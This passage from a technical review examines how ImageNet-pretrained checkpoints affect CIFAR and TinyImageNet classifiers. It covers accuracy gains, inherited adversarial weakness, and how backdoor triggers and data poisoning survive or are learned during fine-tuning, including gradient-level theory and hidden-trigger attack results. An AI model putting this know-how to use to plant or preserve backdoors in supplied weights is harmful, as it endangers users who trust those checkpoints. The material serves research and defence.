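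More recently, *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, October 2026) used ResNet-18 as a baseline for a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. Starting from ImageNet weights rather than random ones raised ResNet-18's accuracy on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images from 83.44% to 85.84%. The researchers compared the two ResNet-18 versions' answers image by image and put the gain between 1.69 and 3.11 points with 95% confidence. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of test images, but not for variation between training runs.

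These levels are low even for pretrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 78.6% on CIFAR-100 from random weights, well above what Chen and colleagues got from the same architecture with pretrained weights. Kornblith and colleagues used larger images and, unlike Chen and colleagues, searched for a good learning rate. These differences are more likely causes of the gap than training length, which was about 102 epochs for Kornblith and colleagues (20,000 steps of 256 images) and 100 for Chen and colleagues.

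The larger feature maps help even though the enlarged image has no extra detail. *Non-discriminative data or weak model?* (2019) tested this on ImageNet with MobileNetV3, a compact network. Enlarging low-resolution images raised accuracy greatly. The method of enlargement hardly mattered, and even spreading the pixels apart and filling the gaps with zeros worked. When the researchers enlarged 112-pixel images to the usual size, accuracy was about 1.5% lower than with full-resolution images.

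The ResNet-18 in the October 2026 study probably suffered from small feature maps. Li and colleagues report 11,181,642 parameters, exactly the number in the standard ImageNet version with a ten-class head, so they must have kept the original first convolution, which immediately shrinks a 32-pixel image. If they also kept the pooling layer after it, most of the last group's weights had no effect, as the previous section explained. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, an 18-layer network scored far above 83% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training.

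In nine of Chen and colleagues' 12 datasets, transferability declined steadily from the third layer or block onwards, as expected if later layers are more specialised. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest this is because filters trained on 224-pixel photographs do not fit the local patterns in 32-pixel pictures.

Li and colleagues also trained the ImageNet network on MNIST's handwritten digits before training it on CIFAR-10. Its final accuracy was 84.04%, so it had lost three quarters of the gain over random weights. Training on very different images can evidently undo much of a checkpoint's benefit, even when the user then trains the network on photographs.

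### TinyImageNet and current networks

Small networks can now do better than the 2018 scores. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) fine-tuned nine compact ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, enlarging all images to 224 pixels and training for at most 20 epochs. EfficientNetV2-S did best on CIFAR-10 (97.57%) and CIFAR-100 (86.98%), and RepViT-M1.0, a 2024 design, did best on TinyImageNet (79.87%). ResNet-18 reached 96.52% on CIFAR-10, 82.53% on CIFAR-100 and 68.22% on TinyImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was more than ten points higher than in Li and colleagues' 32-pixel experiment, with at most a fifth as many epochs of training.

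Shahriar also trained EfficientNet-B0, a network of about four million parameters, from random weights. With the same 20-epoch limit, the pretrained version's accuracy was higher by 5.38 points on CIFAR-10, 14.90 on CIFAR-100 and 20.65 on TinyImageNet. A new run from random weights on a 100-epoch schedule reduced these gaps to 3.29, 10.10 and 17.54 points, but took about five times as long, with training on TinyImageNet taking more than five hours instead of one.

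Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when the starting accuracies differ so much. A fairer measure is the share of errors that pretraining removes. If $p_0$ is the accuracy from random weights and $p_1$ the accuracy from the checkpoint, then

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The table applies this formula to the experiments above, using the 100-epoch runs for EfficientNet-B0. Accuracies are in percent.

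| Dataset | Network | Image width in pixels | Random weights | Checkpoint | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 224 | 94.17 | 96.77 | 2.60 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 94.06 | 97.35 | 3.29 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 32 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 5.1 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 32 | 83.44 | 85.84 | 2.40 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 224 | 78.6 | 84.5 | 5.9 | 28% |
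| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 76.03 | 86.13 | 10.10 | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 32 | 54.6 | 66.3 | 11.7 | 26% |
| TinyImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 60.54 | 78.08 | 17.54 | 44% |

Pretraining raises ResNet-50's accuracy by about twice as many points at 32 pixels as at 224, but only because the network makes many more errors at 32 pixels without it. The share of errors that pretraining removes is slightly smaller at 32 pixels. The gain on TinyImageNet also looks less exceptional by this measure, since pretraining removes a similar share of EfficientNet-B0's errors on CIFAR-100.

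The EfficientNet-B0 figures probably overstate the benefit of pretraining. Shahriar used the same learning rate for pretrained and randomly initialized networks, but randomly initialized networks generally need a higher one. He also ran each setting only once, which matters little for a gap of ten points but much more for the differences of under one point between some of the nine networks.

Much larger backbones have since made linear probing competitive. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on CIFAR-100 for a frozen vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Taking the features from a different point inside the last layer raised these to 95.7% and 84.9%. The best frozen networks in the 2018 comparison reached 93.8% and 79.2%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% and 96.0% for linear probing on backbones that Meta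 trained on unlabelled images. Both figures are higher than those of any fine-tuned network above.

DINOv3 was trained on a far larger dataset than ImageNet, so its scores do not show how much ImageNet pretraining helps. They still matter for security, because a user who can get 99.6% accuracy from a frozen backbone has little reason to fine-tune it, and any backdoor in the supplied weights then stays unchanged.

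At the other extreme, very small networks may gain nothing from pretraining. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) shrank two families of compact networks to as few as 17,000 parameters and tested them on images unlike their training data. For instance, they trained networks to detect objects in colour photographs and tested them on infrared ones. Above about 100,000 parameters, the advantage of ImageNet weights tended to grow with the size of the network. Below that, it fluctuated around zero. The experiments did not include CIFAR, and ResNet-18 has about a hundred times as many parameters as a network at this threshold.

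### Shared images and shared classes

Some of the accuracy gain from pretraining might come from ImageNet containing the new classifier's test images. Kornblith and colleagues searched for such duplicates with a network trained to recognise them. They found up to 137 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and up to 229 of CIFAR-100's in ImageNet's training set. The true numbers are probably lower, because the researchers set the detector to accept some false alarms so that it would miss very few duplicates.

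The fine-tuned NASNet-A Large classified the copied images more accurately than the others, but there were too few copies to change its overall accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 99.27% of the copies and 98.02% of the other images, and including the copies raised its overall accuracy by only 0.02 points, to 98.04%. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 95.63% of the copies and 87.5% of the others, and including the copies added 0.2 points. Pretraining improved this network's accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on CIFAR-100, so duplicates explain very little of the gain.

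Shared classes are harder to deal with, since removing them would mean repeating the pretraining. In a simple example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a frozen ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with a new linear head reached 98.1% accuracy after training on 30 images. A small frozen backbone pretrained only on pictures of airplanes and cars reached 69.5%. As the book notes, ImageNet includes cats and several types of vehicle, so part of ResNet-18's lead came from having seen the target classes before.

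All of TinyImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the 17.54-point gain in Shahriar's experiment is weak evidence of how much pretraining helps with unfamiliar classes. A better test would be to pretrain a network on ImageNet's other 800 classes and then fine-tune it on TinyImageNet.

### Inherited sensitivity to small perturbations

A checkpoint can also pass on weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised networks on adversarial examples in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021; published at AAAI 2023). For each test image, their main attack searched in ten steps for a tiny pixel change that would make the network misclassify it. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

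| Training | Ordinary images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 95.44 | 57.33 |
| Linear probing | 78.48 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.54 | 1.34 |
| Full fine-tuning from an adversarially trained checkpoint | 95.78 | 66.10 |

Zhang, Sang and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each method. With this tuning, pretraining added only 0.1 points on ordinary images, while the pretrained network's accuracy on perturbed images fell almost to zero. The accuracy of the network trained from scratch also fell, to 1.14%, when the perturbations were allowed to be four times as large.

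The last row of the table suggests that the weakness comes from the checkpoint rather than from fine-tuning itself. The checkpoint in that row was trained on ImageNet with perturbed images included, a method called adversarial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 then produced a network that was more resistant than the one trained from scratch, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues found more direct evidence with universal perturbations, which are single faint patterns that each push most images towards a class the attacker chooses. They computed these patterns from the ImageNet checkpoint and added them to images from the new tasks. The patterns clearly reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch. In a separate test on pictures of letters, they computed a pattern from the network after fine-tuning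 and tried it on earlier stages of the same training run. The pattern already worked at the very beginning, before the network could have learned much from the letters.

The inherited weakness was smaller in larger networks. Across seven datasets, the attack removed an average of 81% of a fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy and 69% of a much larger WideResNet-101-2's. The weakness was greater when the new images differed more from ImageNet.

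Zhang, Sang and colleagues compare pretraining to poisoning because the fine-tuned network behaves normally on ordinary images and fails on special ones. A universal perturbation resembles a trigger in that one pattern works on many images. But the weakness is not a backdoor, because it arose from honest training on unaltered photographs. An attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits it and cannot choose an arbitrary one, such as a white square.

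The experiment therefore does not measure how well backdoors persist, but it does show that hidden behaviour in a checkpoint can survive full fine-tuning. Backdoors and fragile features may also differ in how well they last. Zhang, Sang and colleagues suspect that the fragile features help the network classify ordinary images, which would make fine-tuning more likely to preserve them. A feature that detects only an attacker's white square does not help the network classify clean images.

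## Theory: why fine-tuning erases some triggers and leaves others

Training on clean images changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss on those images. Weights that matter only when a trigger is present can therefore survive long training. This can be worked out exactly for a linear head on a frozen backbone, and the result partly applies to full fine-tuning.

### A linear head on frozen features

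Suppose the frozen backbone turns training image $i$ into features $z_i$. The head has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and it converts the scores into probabilities $p_{ic}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p_{ic}$ for the correct classes. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(p_{ic} - [y_i = c]\big)\, z_i$$

where $[y_i = c]$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The term in parentheses is the classifier's error on that image. The gradient is thus a sum of the training images' own feature vectors, and gradient descent can move $w_c$ only along directions that those vectors span.

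Suppose a trigger changes an image's features from $z$ to $z + a v$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $a$ is the strength of the response. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates such a direction in a backdoored network by subtracting the mean features of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger. If $v \cdot z_i = 0$ for every clean training image, the gradient has no component along $v$, so clean training never changes $v \cdot w_c$, the weight that connects the trigger to class $c$.

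### What weight decay removes

Weight decay is the exception. It is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the images contain. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the weight after $T$ steps is

$$v \cdot w_c(T) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \; v \cdot w_c(0)$$

Kornblith and colleagues used $T = 20{,}000$ steps. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the factor is then about $e^{-0.1}$, so about 90% of the weight remains.

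That holds for plain gradient descent. Most experimenters add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum makes decay about ten times as fast. The shares below come from the formula, not from experiments, and assume a constant learning rate and the same $\lambda$.

| Learning rate | Steps | Weight left, no momentum | Weight left, momentum 0.9 |
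|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,000 (about 10 epochs of CIFAR-10) | 98% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 37% | 0.005% |

Decay does little in a short fine-tuning run, but a long run at a high learning rate can erase the connection completely.

### What a new head does

Replacing the head removes the attacker's link from the trigger to "airplane", but the backbone still adds $a v$ to the features of a triggered image. This changes the new head's score for class $c$ by $a\,(v \cdot w_c)$. If the new head starts from random weights, one class has the largest weight along $v$ by chance, and clean training doesn't correct this. The trigger then pushes images towards a class that depends on the random seed. If the head starts at zero, $v \cdot w_c$ stays at zero and the trigger has no effect, at least in this idealised case.

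A random head usually pushes triggered images only weakly toward any one class. PyTorch draws the weights of a 512-input head uniformly from between −0.044 and 0.044, so the largest of a feature's ten class weights exceeds the average of the others by about 0.04. A trigger that excites only one feature would have to raise it by about 125 to overcome a 5-point lead in the class scores, whereas ResNet-18's pooled features are typically around 1.

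A trigger is more dangerous if it moves features along directions that clean images also use. If it gives every picture the features of an airplane, a new head trained on clean airplanes will label triggered pictures "airplane" without any help from the attacker.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) report a result that fits this explanation in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They gave backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s new random heads, then fine-tuned the whole networks on clean images of the same ten classes. Across four attacks, each with 1% or 0.5% poisoned data, the average ASR fell from 89.9% to 52.6%. It fell only to 74.4% when they kept the old heads. Their definition of ASR doesn't exclude target-class images. The new heads started with no learned link to the target class, so clean training probably produced most of the remaining ASR.

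A low ASR also doesn't prove that the backbone has lost the trigger feature. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) removed backdoors from CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s by editing the networks. The implanted trigger quickly regained its effect during retraining, while a new trigger of the same type reached only 1–6% ASR after one step.

### Silent units and shared units

Full fine-tuning can change the backbone as well. Most of its units apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero: $h = \max(0, q)$ with $q = u \cdot x + b$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, and $\delta'$ the gradient at a unit that receives $h$ through the weight $r$, then for each image

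$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \delta\,[q > 0]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \delta'\, h$$

A unit is silent if $q$ is negative on every clean image. Both gradients are then zero, so clean training changes the unit's incoming and outgoing weights only through weight decay. If 90% of each weight remains, the unit keeps 81% of its effect. A unit that clean images also activate receives gradients, so training can overwrite it.

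*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) makes this argument, and *BAN* (2024) also argues that clean fine-tuning fails because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor. Liu and colleagues also built backdoors confined to units that clean images activate. If the argument is right, fine-tuning should weaken these more than ordinary backdoors, which rely on units that clean images barely activate. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

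| Task | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor in shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

The face and speech figures are the shares of triggered test inputs assigned to the target class, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they excluded inputs already in that class. The traffic-sign attack has no target class, so its figure is the relative loss of accuracy. Only the traffic-sign result clearly fits the argument. The argument predicts that the ordinary face backdoor would survive, but fine-tuning removed it. Liu and colleagues identified silent units by their average activation in the last convolutional layer, so some of these units may have responded to a few clean images, or the backdoor may have depended on shared units in earlier layers.

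Kumar and colleagues proved a related result for a two-layer linear network with squared loss. Fine-tuning doesn't change the features of any input direction orthogonal to all the training images, whether the head starts at random or at zero. They were studying accuracy on unfamiliar images, but the algebra also applies to a trigger. The result doesn't imply that a white-square trigger survives fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, because a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values and 50,000 training images almost certainly span all those dimensions, so a patch can be new to the network only through its nonlinear units.

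A more general version treats a network as approximately linear in its weights, the "neural tangent kernel" regime that *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses to analyse backdoor removal. For a single output $f$, a clean training step then changes the output on a triggered image $x_T$ by

$$\Delta f(x_T) = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i e_i \,\nabla f(x_T)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$$

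where $e_i$ is the error on clean image $i$ and the gradients are taken over all the weights. Forgetting depends on how far triggered and clean images rely on the same weights. For a linear head, the product of gradients is just $z_T \cdot z_i$, which gives back the earlier result.

### Where the small model breaks

ResNet-18's pooled features are never negative, so a feature that the trigger raises is orthogonal to the clean ones only if it is exactly zero on every clean image. In practice, features overlap, and even a weak response to clean images can let fine-tuning remove most of the error in the feature's weight. With squared loss and uncorrelated features, $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ leave a share $e^{-\eta T m}$ of the initial error, where $m$ is the feature's mean square on clean images. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 20{,}000$, 98% of the error remains for a feature with a root-mean-square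 value of 0.01 on clean images, but only 14% remains for one with a value of 0.1.

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy erases a trigger more slowly once the classifier fits the clean images, because the errors that drive the gradient shrink. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests these small errors as a reason why fine-tuning on clean images left the sizes of a backdoored model's weights mostly unchanged. A user who adapts a checkpoint to a new task starts with larger errors, so the weights should change more.

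Batch normalisation makes it hard for a unit to stay silent. In training mode it gives each channel a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $|\gamma|$ on the current images. If a ReLU follows directly, a unit stays silent only if $\beta$ is far below zero. Even at $\beta = -3|\gamma|$, a channel with normally distributed values would respond at about one position in 740. Batch normalisation also cancels the effect of weight decay in the convolution before it, because shrinking those weights shrinks the signal and its standard deviation equally.

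A large learning rate can change earlier layers enough that a previously inactive unit starts to activate on clean images. It then receives gradients like any other unit.

In experiments by Min and colleagues, when at least 10% of the data was poisoned, triggered images formed a separate cluster in feature space, and training only the head on clean images cut the ASR below 5%. At 1%, triggered images were mixed in with the target class, and the same treatment failed. This seems to contradict the small model, in which clean training should leave a distinct trigger feature alone. The reason may be that separate clusters can still share many active features, and that Min and colleagues trained the head at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, far above 0.01. Training overwrites a shared feature only if doing so reduces the clean loss. At low poisoning rates, clean target-class images use the same features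 as triggered ones, so clean training maintains the link between those features and the target class.

### Theories that predict forgetting

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. To bring the weights within $\epsilon$ of those that clean training would have produced, their bound on the number of steps is

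$$\frac{\pi\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\pi\sigma_p + (1-\pi)\sigma_b\big)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the original data, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the minimum curvatures of the clean and poisoned losses, and $\gamma_p$ is the maximum curvature of the poisoned loss.

This is consistent with the silent-unit argument, because strong convexity assumes there are no silent directions. In a direction that doesn't affect the loss on clean images, the only curvature comes from weight decay. At the settings above without momentum, the weight takes about $1/(\eta\lambda) = 200{,}000$ steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. The backdoor eventually disappears, but long after most users stop training.

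The bound also implies that more poison makes a backdoor last longer. On CIFAR-10, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that this was true only up to a point, after which survival fell, eventually to zero. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that heavily poisoned networks are easier to clean. The prediction about learning rates was more accurate. A schedule that rose briefly to 0.5 usually removed the backdoor in one update, with accuracy still at 91%.

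Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, start from the assumption that the backdoored weights $\theta_0$ minimise the loss on triggered images, $L_{bd}$. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, then to second order

$$L_{bd}(\theta_0 + t\Delta) - L_{bd}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the curvature of that loss and $t = 1$ is the end of fine-tuning. In their tests, the backdoor loss stayed low at $t = 1$ for three of four attacks, with BadNets the exception. Continuing somewhat further in the same direction raised it sharply at little cost to clean accuracy. The formula explains why distance helps, but $\Delta^\top H \Delta$ can be close to zero if fine-tuning hardly moves the weights that the backdoor needs.

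*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that many backdoors were removed by fine-tuning the whole network or just the backbone for 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with about 1% as much clean data as the original training set. This is evidence that those backdoors were not silent. *BadCLIP++* (2026), by contrast, derives conditions under which clean fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't reduce attack success.

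### How training learns a backdoor

The same gradient explains how poisoned data creates a backdoor. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training images carry the trigger and the label $t$, and clean images don't use $v$. One training step then raises the target-class score of triggered images, through the weight along $v$, by

$$\eta\,\pi\,a^2\,(1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the average probability that the classifier already gives the target class on the poisoned images. Every poisoned image pushes this weight in the same direction, while natural images of a class vary and partly cancel out. Doubling the trigger's strength makes up for having a quarter as many poisoned images.

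Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured the speed of learning directly. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small WideResNet. In every case the loss fell faster on triggered images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the triggered-image loss was almost zero after two epochs. With BadNets, that loss fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

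Wu and colleagues saw the same rapid learning in most of their tests, but their networks learned the small BadNets patch slowly, perhaps because random augmentation of the training images disrupted it. Li, Koren and colleagues planted their backdoors without such augmentation, which could explain the difference. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) also reports that training dynamics differ between attacks, so although networks tend to learn backdoors quickly, rapid learning is not a reliable sign of poisoning.

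Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, examined what makes a classifier learn a backdoor quickly. They gave the loss on the poisoned images a weight between 0 and 1 and measured how steeply the loss on triggered test images fell as this weight rose from 0. For a single direction in the small model, their formula reduces to a slope of about

$$-\frac{g^2}{k + \lambda}$$

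where $g$ is the gradient of the poisoned loss, $k$ the curvature of the clean loss and $\lambda$ the strength of regularisation such as weight decay. The slope is steepest where clean images barely use the direction and $k$ is close to zero. The connections that clean training is slowest to erase are therefore also the easiest to create.

In their experiments, more poisoned data, larger or more visible triggers, and weaker regularisation each sped up backdoor learning. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers used frozen features from a pretrained AlexNet, and some of the strongly regularised ones resisted the trigger and still classified clean images well.

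They also fine-tuned pretrained ResNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label. Each class had a different target, so no image counted toward this share just because it already belonged to its target class.

| Poisoned data | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
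| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every case. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to its complexity, but its checkpoint also had better features. They trained neither network from scratch, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two predictions for a clean checkpoint

These mechanisms support two opposite predictions about what happens when a user fine-tunes a clean checkpoint on poisoned data.

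One is that pretraining makes the backdoor harder to learn. An ImageNet backbone recognises a cat well from the start, so the trigger has to overcome a large lead $m$ in the cat score before the picture becomes an "airplane":

$$a\,(v \cdot w_{\text{airplane}} - v \cdot w_{\text{cat}}) > m$$

Fine-tuning also tends to use a low learning rate and few epochs, so the weight along $v$ grows less. If the backbone is frozen and none of its features respond to the trigger, the head cannot learn the backdoor.

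Pretraining can also make the backdoor easier to learn. The backbone already responds to many edges, corners and colours. If one of its features reacts strongly to a white square and rarely to ordinary pictures, the head only has to give that feature a large weight. High accuracy on natural images can also help the attacker. When the classifier confidently classifies a poisoned picture as a cat, $1 - p_t$ is close to 1 and the gradient towards "airplane" is large. As the errors on clean images shrink, poisoned images supply a growing share of the total gradient.

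Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a related problem exactly for a single neuron that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. With $\pi$ now the poisoned share of one class, the trigger strength needed for a given ASR grows as

$$a \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(frozen features)}, \qquad a \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}$$

If the number of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work on a classifier with frozen features, but only about three times as strong if the classifier learns its features. On data modelled on two MNIST digits, with 1% of examples poisoned, the same trigger's attack success rate on images from the non-target class was 15% without feature learning and 97% with it.

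This seems to favour the prediction that pretraining protects the user, at least in linear probing. But the frozen features in this comparison don't respond to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also analysed features that respond partially, and found that the easier $\pi^{-1/4}$ law applies once the response exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% at 1% poison and 10% at 0.01%. Their theory can therefore support either prediction, depending on how strongly the ImageNet features already respond to the trigger, and they did not test a pretrained checkpoint.

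An experimenter can measure a checkpoint's response to a trigger before any further training by adding the trigger to clean images and comparing the average features before and after. A large shift in features that are barely active on clean images would make the trigger easier to learn. A small shift would protect a user who keeps the backbone frozen, but full fine-tuning could still create a feature that detects the trigger.

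## Experiments with a clean checkpoint and poisoned training data

A clean checkpoint does not reliably protect a user whose training pictures are poisoned. In one experiment that compared training with and without ImageNet pretraining on identical data, pretraining made a backdoor harder to learn. But a public checkpoint can help the attacker, particularly if the user keeps its backbone frozen. The effect depends largely on which layers the user trains and whether the poisoned pictures have wrong labels.

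### The same poisoned data from two starting points

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, trained two networks on the same version of CIFAR-10, which contained 100 poisoned images. One network started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet. The trigger, called Mosaic, was a pattern of altered pixels repeated across the whole picture. The pretrained network had a significantly lower attack success rate (ASR), measured on images outside the target class, especially during the first 100,000 training steps.

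Wang and colleagues think that the trigger and the natural features compete early in training, and that the trigger helps a network less once it has learned to recognise the target class by its natural features. This fits the gradient formula in the previous section, which implies that a network learns a backdoor more slowly if it already gives the target class a high probability. The poisoned pictures in this attack really show the target class, so good natural features are enough to classify them. If the network gives the target class an average probability of 0.99 on these pictures instead of 0.6, each training step strengthens the link between trigger and target class only a fortieth as much.

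However, this is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot, show the result in a single figure and give no success rates in the text. They were also studying semi-supervised learning, in which only a few images have labels (4,000 in their main CIFAR-10 experiments) and the network labels the rest from its own confident predictions. Their attacker poisons only unlabelled images, so the network cannot learn the backdoor until it starts assigning those images to the target class. In ordinary training, poisoned images have the target label from the first step.

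The protection may also be temporary. 100,000 steps is only 5% of the 2,000,000 in Wang and colleagues' main experiments. Someone who fine-tunes for 20,000 steps, as Kornblith and colleagues did, might stop before a pretrained network loses it. But the network may lose it much sooner with ordinary labels, since Li, Koren and colleagues saw networks learn most backdoors within two epochs.

### The attacker's copy of the network

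An attacker can download the same popular ImageNet checkpoint as the victim and see exactly which features it produces for any picture. A network that an attacker uses this way, as a stand-in for the victim's, is called a surrogate. If the victim trains from random weights instead, the attacker has never seen the resulting network, so any surrogate will match it less exactly.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) considers a user who downloads an ImageNet network and collects training pictures from the web, including poisoned ones that an attacker has put there. The poisoned pictures look like ordinary members of the target class, have the correct label and do not contain the trigger. But small changes to their pixels give them nearly the same features as triggered pictures from another class, called the source class. For example, a person checking the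 data sees a correctly labelled dog, but the frozen backbone produces features that are nearly those of a cat with the trigger, and the head is trained on these features with the label "dog".

The attacker does not need to know the head, which the user will train later. Let $g$ be the frozen backbone, $z$ a poisoned picture and $T(x)$ a triggered picture from the source class. Suppose the trained head scores $z$ higher for the target class $t$ than for another class $c$, by a margin $m$. It must then also prefer $t$ to $c$ for the triggered picture if

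$$\|g(z) - g(T(x))\| < \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_c\|}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_c$ are the head's weight vectors for the two classes. If the features are close enough, any linear head that learns the poisoned picture's label with a clear margin will also misclassify the triggered one.

Full fine-tuning breaks this guarantee because it changes the backbone. The two pictures may have had similar features in the checkpoint, but training can make those features differ, and the poisoned picture still contains a visible dog that the network can use to predict the correct label. Even a backbone with frozen weights can come to differ from the attacker's copy if the user's software keeps updating its batch-normalisation statistics.

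### Hidden triggers and frozen layers

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet with every layer frozen except the last. The new task was to distinguish two ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones from the target class and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger was a patch of random colours, 30 pixels wide, pasted at random positions on pictures 224 pixels wide.

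Across ten pairs of classes, the poisoned classifier correctly classified 98.2% of clean test images but only 43.7% of triggered source-class images. A classifier trained without poison correctly classified 98.7% of the triggered images, so the patch alone did little damage. Since there were only two classes, every misclassified source-class image was assigned to the attacker's target class, and the attack success rate (ASR) was therefore 56.3%.

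The attack success rate rose from 37.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide to 88.2% with one 60 pixels wide, although the largest patch probably hid some of the objects.

Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the user trained more layers. To test this, they matched the poisoned pictures to triggered ones at AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then trained either the final layer alone or all three fully connected layers from random weights. The ASR was 49.6% with one layer trained and 35.4% with three, and clean accuracy stayed above 98% in both cases.

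The convolutional layers were frozen both times, so the attacker had an exact copy of the part of the network that produced the matched features. The additional trainable layers apparently learned to separate pictures that the frozen layers had made similar. This was still far from full fine-tuning, which might weaken the attack more. The size of the drop is uncertain, because results varied greatly between class pairs and the reported margins of error (16 and 18 points) are larger than the drop.

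A hidden trigger is harder to plant if it has to work on every class. In a 20-class task with 400 poisoned pictures, the attack success rate (ASR) was 69.3% for pictures from one source class, but 30.7% when the trigger had to work on pictures from all the other classes. Random guessing would give 5%.

### Known and unknown backbones

AlexNet had already been trained on the classes that Saha and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues objected that such tests are not real transfer learning because the pretraining data and the new data overlap. They repeated several attacks under standardized conditions, including transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

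Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the hidden-trigger attack in its original CIFAR-10 set-up, which used a version of AlexNet, and it succeeded in 69% of trials. With a ResNet-18 instead, it succeeded in 18% of trials when the network was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 25% when it was pretrained on CIFAR-100. The change of architecture alone could therefore explain the whole drop to 25%, though Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable.

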